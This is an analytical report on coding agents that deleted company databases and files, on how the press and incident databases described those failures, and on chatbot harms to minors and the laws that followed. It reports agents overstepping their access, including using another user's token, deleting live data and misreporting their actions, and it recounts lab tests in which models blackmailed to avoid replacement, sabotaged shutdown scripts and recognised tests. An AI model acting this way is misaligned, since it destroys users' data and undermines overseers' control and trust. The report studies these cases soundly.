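| Guardrail in the coding tool | Planning mode | None announced by Cursor | None announced | Check on the target of a deletion |
| Reach of the credentials | Separate development and live databases | Railway to make its choice of tokens clearer | Peer review before access to live systems | Advice to use narrower modes |
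| Backups | Better rollback | 48-hour delay before data and backups are deleted | None announced | None announced |
| Supervision | None announced | None announced | Same peer review | Same advice, since the narrower modes call for approval |

The strongest entries are Replit's separate databases and Railway's delay, because they work even if the model repeats its mistake and the user isn't watching. Most of the first row is empty, partly because Replit and Railway did not train the models involved, and Anthropic, which did, had said nothing about PocketOS. OpenAI, which makes both the model and the coding tool, is the only company in the table reported to have changed the model.

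### Did the fixes stop it from happening again?

Each company's repairs may well have worked, but they protected only its own customers. In July 2025 Masad wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live database. Nine months later, in the text that Crane calls a confession, Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only staging. Replit had fixed this confusion between test and live systems for its own users, but its fix did not protect a company using Cursor and Railway.

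Codex users had reported similar losses before GPT-5.6. A script GPT-5.3 Codex wrote to clear temporary folders wiped a user's drive because of a misplaced backslash, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user's report to OpenAI's developer forum, describes files vanishing from several folders and the desktop on 7 March, while GPT-5.4 was in full access mode. The mistakes differed, but in July Codex again deleted files outside where it was supposed to be working.

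In September 2026, after OpenAI's August fix, a similar failure happened in another company's product, Claude Code. A developer had asked it to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. In the last, the test folder contained 614 "junctions", Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the originals. The agent followed them while cleaning up and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored history that could have restored them (TechRadar's *'I broke something'*). Earlier in the year, another developer had blamed Claude for the loss of a live system with two and a half years of records (HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*).

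These incidents show that one vendor's fix does not carry over to other vendors. No regulator oversees repairs to coding agents as NHTSA does for cars, so each vendor tends to learn from its own customers' losses. The incidents don't show that agents are becoming more destructive. Far more people used agents in 2026 than in 2025, so accidents could rise even as the risk per task fell, and some of the reports may be wrong about the cause.

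### How responsibility moved to customers

Coding agents have permission settings that determine what they may do alone and what needs a person's approval. According to OpenAI's documentation from March 2026, Codex by default had no network access, could write only in the folder it was working on, and asked for approval before exceeding those limits. If a user approves a harmful command or turns off the approval requests, the vendor can point to that choice.

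People often let agents run commands without properly reviewing them, for understandable reasons. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI post written before the July deletions, describes three ways in which approval prompts make users less safe. Some users get frustrated and switch to full access. Others write blanket rules. In OpenAI's own internal traffic, "a sizable minority" of users had allowed every command that began with the word "python", which lets an agent do almost anything, including delete files. The rest may approve commands they don't understand, because they lack the expertise or are tired of being asked.

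Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code approve about 93% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are harmless and deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But a user who has rightly approved dozens of requests in a row will find it harder to notice one that should be refused, particularly when it looks like the others. A destructive request can be as short as a harmless one, as with the single-line request that destroyed PocketOS's database.

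Supervision is even less useful after the command has run. Nobody could have intervened in the nine seconds at PocketOS, and the developer who lost 48,000 files had less than two minutes.

OpenAI knew all this when it explained the July deletions by saying that most of the users had full access mode on. The explanation was accurate, and the company did not use it to deny responsibility. But OpenAI offered this mode to customers while withholding it from its own staff. The internal settings it has published allow Codex to run only in read-only mode or with writing limited to chosen folders.

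The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when an automated system they only partly controlled fails. The operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, much of the blame fell on operators who had been working with confusing information from automated systems.

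The idea fits some of the deletions better than others. It clearly fits Amazon's account of Kiro, if the Financial Times was right that the agent itself chose to delete the environment. A developer who switches off every safeguard and keeps no backups has more control than a pilot whose instruments have failed, and deserves more of the blame. Crane is in between. He left a powerful token in a file, but he says Railway gave no warning of how powerful it was, and Railway largely agrees that its design was confusing. The rental firms that lost their bookings had no control over any of this.

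Other users were quick to blame the victim. On Reddit, the consensus was that the loss of the 48,000 files showed "a major skill issue". When a Railway customer, sungkhum, asked about PocketOS on the company's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one person replied that anyone who didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did" should be fine. People in the same thread also called the reach of Railway's tokens dangerous and asked for narrower ones. Blame from other users helps vendors, who can stay gracious in public, as Masad and Sottiaux did, while their customers argue about who was at fault.

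Contracts assign much of the responsibility in advance. Software has long been sold "as is", and vendors' terms for AI services generally leave customers responsible for checking the output and for what happens on their accounts. A chatbot's user can read the output before using it, but an agent's output may be a command that has already run. A clause that makes the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions therefore creates a duty that nobody can carry out in time when the agent runs in full access mode.

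Such a clause binds only those who agree to it, so PocketOS's contracts with Cursor and Railway could bind PocketOS but not the rental firms, which had signed neither. The firms' first claim would be against PocketOS, a small business, which would then have to try to recover the money from Cursor and Railway despite terms written to prevent that. Crane said he had contacted lawyers. By the next evening Railway had restored his data, which left him with a much smaller loss to sue over.

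Public bodies could hardly have missed these failures. The OECD's monitor lists the deletion at PocketOS and the July losses (*OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026). But the monitor only collects and classifies news reports, partly with AI, and a listing does not require any government to act.

### Is narrow access the answer?

Many engineers would say that limiting an agent's access matters more than deciding whom to blame. A model will sometimes generate a destructive command, so they would keep the agent from accessing anything it must not destroy. Vaughan makes this argument about Codex. He found that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion had happened in full access mode, without a sandbox or approval settings. He relied only on public reports and does not know how many people were using each mode, but his finding agrees with OpenAI's own and with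 how a sandbox works.

Like a database credential that cannot delete records, this remedy works equally well against a misread instruction, a mishandled $HOME and an agent that is deliberately misbehaving. Backups the agent could not reach would also have saved Mastiff's editors months of work, regardless of who or what deleted the season.

Sandboxes can also block legitimate work, since some jobs require deletion and an agent confined to one folder cannot put a new version of a website online. Trębacz and colleagues point out that these restrictions drive users to give agents full access. As a compromise, OpenAI has a second model review requests that reach beyond the sandbox, but it warns that this does not guarantee security. A sandbox can also restrict the wrong thing. Limits on writing files would not have saved PocketOS if the agent could still use the network and read a file containing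 a token with full powers.

Narrow access does not settle who is responsible either. A customer can choose a limited token only if the host offers one and explains it. Crane asked for tokens limited by operation, backups stored apart from the data, and deletion confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message. An "are you sure?" prompt would achieve little, since an agent can answer yes. These are all engineering fixes, and the vendor would have to build nearly all of them. The customer's part is to choose the narrow option once it exists and to keep a backup somewhere else.

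## How did journalists and officials describe agent failures and alarming test results?

When a coding agent deleted a company's data, journalists tended to open with what the agent did and what it wrote afterwards. Many discussed permissions and backups only later in the story, and regulation hardly came up. Laboratory tests in which models tried blackmail or avoided shutdown also made alarming headlines, but people argued mostly about whether the tests meant anything.

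### Ten articles about two deletions

Ten articles from ten outlets give a rough picture. Nine cover PocketOS and one covers Replit.

Four headlines about an AI agent deleting a company's database used the word "rogue": *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026); Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*; Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*; and Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*.

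Five other articles put an apology or confession in the headline or just below it: Nolan's (2025) *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, Farrant's (2026) *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, a Live Science article, and Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession*. Only The Indian Express's *No warning, no confirmation* led with a missing safeguard, but it blamed "a rogue AI agent" in its second paragraph.

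In the table, "yes" means the theme appears in the headline, the subheading or summary, or the first two paragraphs. "Later" means it appears only further down.

| Article | Rogue, haywire or panic | Confession, apology or admission | Access, missing checks or backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan, Fortune | Yes | Yes | Later |
| Farrant, Euronews | No | Yes | Later |
| Leib, ABC News | Yes | Later | Later |
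| Gizmodo | No | Yes | Yes |
| Live Science | No | Yes | Later |
| Tom's Hardware | Yes | Later | Yes |
| Computing | Yes | Later | Yes |
| Jacobs, TechSpot | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Indian Express | Yes | Later | Yes |
| Geo News | Yes | Yes | No |

Six of the ten articles opened with rogue or panic language, six opened with confession language, and every article used at least one of the two in its opening. Five openings also mentioned the weaknesses that let the deletion happen. None of the articles mentioned regulation. Farrant came closest, with a closing line about governments worrying over cybersecurity.

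This is a small sample of English-language articles, found by searching and heavily weighted towards one incident. Several largely retell Crane's post on X, so they aren't ten independent judgements. A few of the codings are also debatable. Nolan, for example, mentions the missing separation between databases only when listing Replit's fixes.

Headlines outside the sample were often similar. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* called a false statement a lie, and *The machines are rising* (Sherman, 2026), in the Cape Argus, went further. But Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* was mostly about tokens, missing checks and badly placed backups.

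Reporters took much of this vocabulary from the victims. "Written confession" was Crane's phrase, and Lemkin wrote on X that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze", in a post that SFist reproduced. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then adopted the word too, blaming a "rogue customer AI" in a statement to Leib. He also admitted the flaw in Railway's system, but his wording placed responsibility for the agent on the customer.

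Only Nolan and Leib described a technical repair. Most of the other eight articles probably appeared too early to mention one, since Railway explained its fix four days after the deletion. Still, none of the eight would have led readers to think the bug had been fixed, so the bug explanation can hardly have reassured them. The articles didn't mention regulation, but there was no official action to report, so the omission doesn't show that journalists kept officials from acting.

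### What a confession is worth

An agent's confession is text that a model generates because somebody asks for it. When a user asks an agent why it deleted a database, the model receives the conversation, including the commands it issued, its rules and the user's complaint. The model then writes a likely continuation. It can usually list the commands correctly because they are in the conversation. But it has no log of the computation behind them, so the reasons it gives may be plausible but untrue.

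In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked, the model described the usual school method of carrying the one.

The wording of a question can also affect how an agent describes its failure. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked the Replit agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already stated the accusation, and a model that tends to agree with its user will probably confirm it. Lemkin also had the agent write an apology email, which he said contained lies or half-truths. Replit later blamed "hallucination" for the agent's false claim that the data was unrecoverable, SFist reported.

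The passages Crane published from his agent's statement also put all the blame on the agent. They never mentioned that Railway had kept the backups with the data, although Crane blamed Railway more than the agent. Gizmodo sensibly concluded that a chatbot "can’t actually confess to anything", and its writer added that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own. Live Science also warned that the statement might be sycophantic, but most of the sample included no such caution. Jacobs wrote that the model's "own postmortem made clear" what it had skipped. By June 2026 ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, was telling its members that the agent had "explained" that it ignored its guardrails.

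An agent's admission of error is still some evidence. Crane's agent wrote that it had not checked whether the volume was shared between environments, and anyone with the log of its commands could verify that. What the model wrote before it acted would be better evidence of the cause, as would repeated runs of the same task with one condition changed at a time, which is how xAI tested Grok's instructions.

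Headlines quoting an AI's confession have continued since the PocketOS incident. On 30 July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one. The quotation in the headline means "The database is destroyed. I am to blame". The subheading, about the consequences of unrestricted rights, was more useful.

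### Does the wording shift blame?

Experiments suggest that wording can shift blame, though not always in the direction critics expect. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky (2010) gave people descriptions of accidents that differed only in phrasing, like "she ignited the napkin" and "the napkin ignited". People who read the first kind assigned more blame and wanted higher payments for the damage. "AI agent deletes database" has the same structure as the first kind, with the software in place of the person.

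In 2020 Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied reactions to a portrait made with AI, describing the system to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. The agent description shifted responsibility away from the artist and towards the people who built the technology. If that carries over to coding agents, calling one "rogue" could shift blame from the customer to the vendor. In a 2014 driving-simulator study, however, Adam Waytz and colleagues found that people blamed a self-driving car less for a crash when it had a name and a voice, though another driver had caused that crash.

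None of these studies used headlines about deleted data or tested officials. They make it plausible that the word "rogue" changes whom readers blame, but they can't show that it changed what any government did.

### What the incident databases record

The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classified both deletions as "AI Incidents" that caused economic and reputational harm.

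An AI writes the OECD monitor's summaries and the reasons for its labels, and the entries on both deletions contain errors. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* cites "permanent data loss" to explain its label, although Lemkin had recovered his data. The PocketOS entry lists the industry as real estate, presumably because the software serves "rental" companies. It attributes the deletion to the agent's "autonomous decision" and doesn't mention the token or the way Railway stored backups. The monitor tags the Replit case with the accountability principle but not the PocketOS case, where more companies shared the responsibility. Each page carries a warning not to report its contents as the OECD's official view.

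The AI Incident Database, a separate public catalogue, has human editors and uses more cautious wording. Its entry *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) files the case under a title that includes "Reportedly". The incident's main record lists Cursor, its maker Anysphere, and Anthropic as the system's alleged developers, and PocketOS and Crane as its alleged deployers. Railway's API appears only under "implicated AI systems", although an API that deletes storage isn't AI. The database's *Replit* entry lists Replit as both developer and deployer.

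An official could learn from either database that a deletion had happened, but would need the vendor's account, and preferably the logs, to find out why it happened or whether the repair worked. The report counts, five for Replit and three for PocketOS, measure how much coverage the editors gathered, not how much harm anyone suffered.

### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

Anthropic itself published the blackmail result, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails revealing that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing Claude's values, Claude tried to blackmail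 the engineer in 84% of runs.

Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model had little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. According to the card, when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical methods such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% rate comes from one staged dilemma and does not measure how often a deployed model would blackmail anyone. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and found similar behaviour in most of them, but it knew of no case in real use.

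Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler test in which a model had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the computer down. The model could tamper with the script and carry on. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in seven of 100 runs when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 when they didn't.

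Some people took the results as warnings. The BBC reported that an AI system "resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Judd Rosenblatt, who runs an AI company, used Palisade's figures in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*.

Others objected that the tests were artificial. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, reran Palisade's test and argued that the model's instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. But Palisade reported in a fuller paper in September 2025 that several newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when instructed not to.

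The DeepMind result is good evidence against a will to survive, but it is less reassuring about agents in use. Users often write ambiguous instructions, and a model that puts finishing the task first can do the same damage whether or not it "wants" anything. Crane's agent was also trying to finish a routine task.

### Trained away?

Anthropic has since treated blackmail as a problem it solved in training. In May 2026 it reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. It also reported that teaching the model why good behaviour was right helped more than training it on examples of that behaviour in similar scenarios. Anthropic was explaining a learned tendency as a fixable bug, and it gave more evidence than most such explanations include.

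Models have become better at recognising tests, which makes good results harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw the model remark that it was being tested. The remarks were so frequent that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without much more work. A model that never blackmails anyone in a famous test scenario may have learned better values or may just recognise the scenario.

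A model with better scores can still be more dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but said it probably posed the greatest alignment risk, because people give more capable models harder work and more freedom. Other developers also had mixed results. OpenAI, for example, admitted that GPT-5.6 took more unacceptable actions than its predecessor.

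### What officials made of the tests

In the United States, the blackmail test came up in Congress within weeks, at a June 2025 House hearing on AI competition with China. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, argued that nobody would want an AI system to design its successor if it occasionally tried blackmail. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed releasing any AI, American or Chinese, before people knew it was safe.

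In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. The incidents their bill covered included loss of control and "scheming behavior". The term "scheming" comes from AI safety research, but that doesn't prove that any particular test prompted the bill.

California's legislators were more careful about staged results. The state's frontier AI law, signed that same month, requires developers to report when a model deceives them to subvert their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, so Anthropic would not have had to report its blackmail test.

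The White House's best-known dismissal came in October 2025, when David Sacks, then its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Clark cited a system card showing signs that a new model was aware of its situation. Sacks complained about lobbying and state laws but didn't dispute any test result. Three months earlier, the administration's own AI Action Plan had called the inner workings of frontier AI systems "poorly understood" and recommended research on controlling them.

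In July 2025, researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute published a more detailed criticism of the methods used to study AI scheming. They compared this work to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists had read too much into anecdotes, and asked for control conditions and less talk of what models "want". They still thought the risk of scheming was worth studying.

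### Exaggerated or trivialised?

Critics have a good case that the press exaggerated the agents' intentions. Words such as "lies", "panicked" and "rogue" imply motives that nobody had established. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* called the loss of 48,000 files to Claude Code "a terrifying warning", although the cause was an ordinary problem with linked folders. Reporting an 84% blackmail rate without explaining that the test scenario was staged misleads in the same way.

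But the press also made light of real losses. Farrant's subheading ended with "Whoopsy!" Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that social media users compared PocketOS to a joke from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*. A Fast Company piece, excerpted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, called the Replit deletion "not a catastrophic software failure" but also said the agent had gone "full HAL 9000", after the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

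Companies can play down AI's part before reporters see anything. Fortune (2026) described an Amazon document about a "trend of incidents" that had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that this incident's cause was "unrelated to AI". The deletion doesn't prove that the original wording was right, but without the leak, outsiders would not have known that AI's role was in dispute.

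On balance, the reporters' more serious failure was treating the tests and the deletions as separate stories. The Opus 4.6 system card warned in February 2026 that the model could be too eager to finish a task. In one case it lacked the login it needed, found an access token belonging to another user, and used it without asking. In April the same model found a token in an unrelated file and deleted PocketOS's database. None of the ten articles mentioned the warning.

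## Why did chatbot harms to minors lead to laws?

Chatbot harms to children led to several new laws. Companies announced repairs after these harms, as they did after AI agents deleted databases, which led to no new laws. After the harms to children, some legislators cited the repairs as evidence that the product had been dangerous, and others wrote similar measures into law.

### From the first lawsuit to the first laws

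In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had killed himself that February after a long romantic and sexual exchange with one of the service's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

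Legislators were already working on chatbot laws. New York passed a companion-chatbot law with its budget that month. It requires operators to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026). In California, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 had passed the state Senate 28 to 5 before July.

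The events that drew the most attention came later that summer. On 14 August Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

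On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots used by children. The FTC was collecting information and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Five days later three parents, including Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley.

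On 13 October California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 and hours later vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064 (Newsday, 2025). On 28 October Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly offer them chatbots that engage in sexual conversations or encourage suicide. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December. The draft required a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

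### What the companies changed

| Company and date | Change | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, late 2024 | Referrals to a crisis line, reminders after an hour's use, and a separate model for under-18s | It relied on the age that users gave. |
| Meta, August 2025 | Withdrew the passages on romantic chats and trained its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | Outsiders could not see the revised rules or test them fully. |
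| OpenAI, September 2025 | Parental controls, including quiet hours and alerts about signs of acute distress | They worked only if a parent and child linked their accounts. |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s | It depended on identifying minors correctly. |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | Age prediction, which estimates from an account's use whether the user is a minor and applies stricter settings | It can mistake adults for children and children for adults. |

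Character.AI's ban was the strongest of these changes because a child who cannot open the chat is safe from anything the model might write. The other changes mostly made harmful conversations less likely, or made parents more likely to notice them.

On the day of the Adam Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. It was describing a limitation of the trained model, not a bad update that it could roll back. Meta came closer to a bug explanation when it called the passages in its rules erroneous and said it had removed them.

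### What legislators made of the fixes

California's legislative staff knew that OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic GPT-4o update but were not reassured. *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), a July bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, acknowledges that "OpenAI responded quickly" but, in the same sentence, treats the episode as part of a growing body of evidence that chatbots can affect users' mental health. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of a bill that was vetoed, repeats the passage. That bill would have stopped companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably engage in any of six kinds of behaviour, including excessive sycophancy.

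Hawley complained that Meta had retracted the passages only after it was caught, and he opened an inquiry the next day. OpenAI announced plans for age prediction on the morning of the September hearing. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called that a common tactic for companies facing damaging testimony. When the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, Blumenthal did not discuss any particular fix. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" he said, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. The vote was 22 to 0, even though Character.AI had already closed its open-ended chats to minors.

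The industry did try one argument close to a bug explanation. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) records an objection from TechNet, a trade association, that the bill would let users sue over trivial violations, such as "a glitch" that stopped a reminder due every three hours from appearing. Legislators kept the right to sue, with damages of at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

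Industry groups had more success with a different argument. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told Newsom that AB 1064 would in effect bar minors from general-purpose AI, because no company could show that its model was "not foreseeably capable" of the listed behaviours. This objection was reasonable, because no developer can entirely rule out a learned tendency. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the bill might amount to a ban. He also pointed to SB 243, which he had just signed, and promised another bill the following year.

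The veto is a clear case of an official blocking regulation and recording his reasons, which did not include the companies' repairs. The repairs may still have influenced him privately. Common Sense Media blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), but the group had sponsored the bill and was hardly neutral.

Newsom kept his promise. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which includes "Adam's Law". The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) sets out its main duties:

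- Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.
- By default, children may use a companion chatbot for no more than one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent can change this.
- Operators must offer parental controls and actively promote them.
- They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child or using excessive flattery.

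The first three resemble features OpenAI and Character.AI had already introduced voluntarily, but a company can drop a voluntary feature at any time. With the fourth, the legislature replaced AB 1064's near-impossible standard with one of reasonable effort, accepting that developers cannot guarantee a chatbot's behaviour. Congress has also considered making parental controls mandatory. The CHATBOT Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved in August 2026, would require family accounts and parental consent (Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026)).

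### Why these harms moved legislators

Legislators could name the victims. Padilla wrote that the death of a teenager in Florida had made it "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children". California's second law is named after Adam Raine. The agent deletions mostly harmed businesses, and in the best-known cases the victims got their data back. Some individuals permanently lost personal files, but these losses were not serious enough to inspire a law.

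The families also had evidence that didn't come from the companies. Sewell's and Adam's conversations became public through their parents' lawsuits and press reports, and the official analysis of AB 1064 reprints long passages from both. But when an AI agent deletes data, the fullest account often comes from the vendor. One reason for the difference is that contracts and the economic loss rule don't stop a family from suing over a death. By September 2026, NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children (*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, 2026).

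Parents then took their evidence to Congress. Blumenthal said the GUARD Act had "directly resulted" from bipartisan work that included the hearing with Raine, Garcia and a Texas mother, Mandy Furniss. His statement is unusually direct evidence of cause because he sponsored the bill, although politicians have an interest in crediting parents. Bereaved parents also watched the committee vote, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. Crane's story about PocketOS reached millions of readers, but no committee appears to have asked him to testify.

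Families of minors harmed by chatbots had an established coalition ready to help them. Parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths had campaigned for years for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. It passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024, but the House never took it up, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal co-wrote both KOSA and the GUARD Act, and Common Sense Media had long worked on children's use of media before it took up chatbots. No comparable organisation existed for people who had lost data to an AI agent.

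Legislators also had laws to copy. AB 1064 took its definition of a companion chatbot from New York's first chatbot law and its method of checking ages from a California law on addictive social media feeds. New York's second chatbot law, signed on 28 October 2026, builds on the age rules in the state's social media law. Several other states, including Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington, introduced bills largely modelled on SB 243, according to NPR. A legislator who wanted to regulate coding agents would have had no similar law to copy. Europe's new product liability rules come closest, but they exclude most business losses.

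Attorneys general could act without a new statute because state laws already prohibit unfair and deceptive practices towards consumers. They had written to AI companies about children in August 2025 and again in December, in the letter that cited OpenAI's postmortem. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Associated Press, *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026). These laws also protect some small businesses, and a coding tool that advertises guardrails it doesn't have might well be deceptive. But no attorney general appears to have used them to pursue a case over data deleted by a coding tool.

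These influences arrived together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. China adopted its rules without public testimony from bereaved parents, which suggests that concern about children can be enough for a government that already controls online content closely. KOSA had nearly all of these influences behind it and still stalled in the House, so they don't guarantee a law.

### Grok's sexualised images

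xAI provides a second comparison, because the same chatbot caused two scandals within about six months and governments responded very differently. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has clashed with Musk, extrapolated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

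On 2 January 2026 a post from Grok's account blamed "lapses in safeguards" that were being urgently fixed. The chatbot may have generated the post itself, but it reads like any other bug explanation. xAI's changes came in stages:

1. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims, because it made the creation of unlawful images a premium service.
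2. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well.

The second change addressed the harm more directly but was incomplete. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing sexualised images. But when Reuters reporters later asked the Grok chatbot to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the people shown had not consented, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests.

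Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and the Philippines followed within days. All three restored access by early February, after the company promised stronger safeguards. In these countries, the promise of a fix persuaded officials to lift the block, although they could reimpose it and Indonesia called its decision conditional. Officials elsewhere welcomed the changes but still pursued investigations. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, kept open the investigation it had begun on 12 January. California's attorney general began one on 14 January, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

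The European Union also amended its AI Act, after members of the European Parliament pressed for a ban following the scandal. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The same amendments postponed the Act's broader duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 had led to no new law. xAI offered a fix both times, and it explained the posts in more detail than the images. But the harms differed. The images had identifiable victims, some of them children, and many countries already had laws against such pictures. Offensive speech about whole groups is harder to regulate, particularly in the United States. By January 2026 regulators had also seen several earlier failures from xAI, which may have made them less patient.

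### What the laws leave out

SB 243 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The July 2025 version would have required regular independent audits and reminders every three hours for all users. Amendments on 4 September, nine days after the Raines filed their lawsuit, replaced the audits with self-reporting and limited the reminders to users the operator knew were minors. They also exempted video games and smart speakers. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support and warned that the bill would give parents "a false sense of protection".

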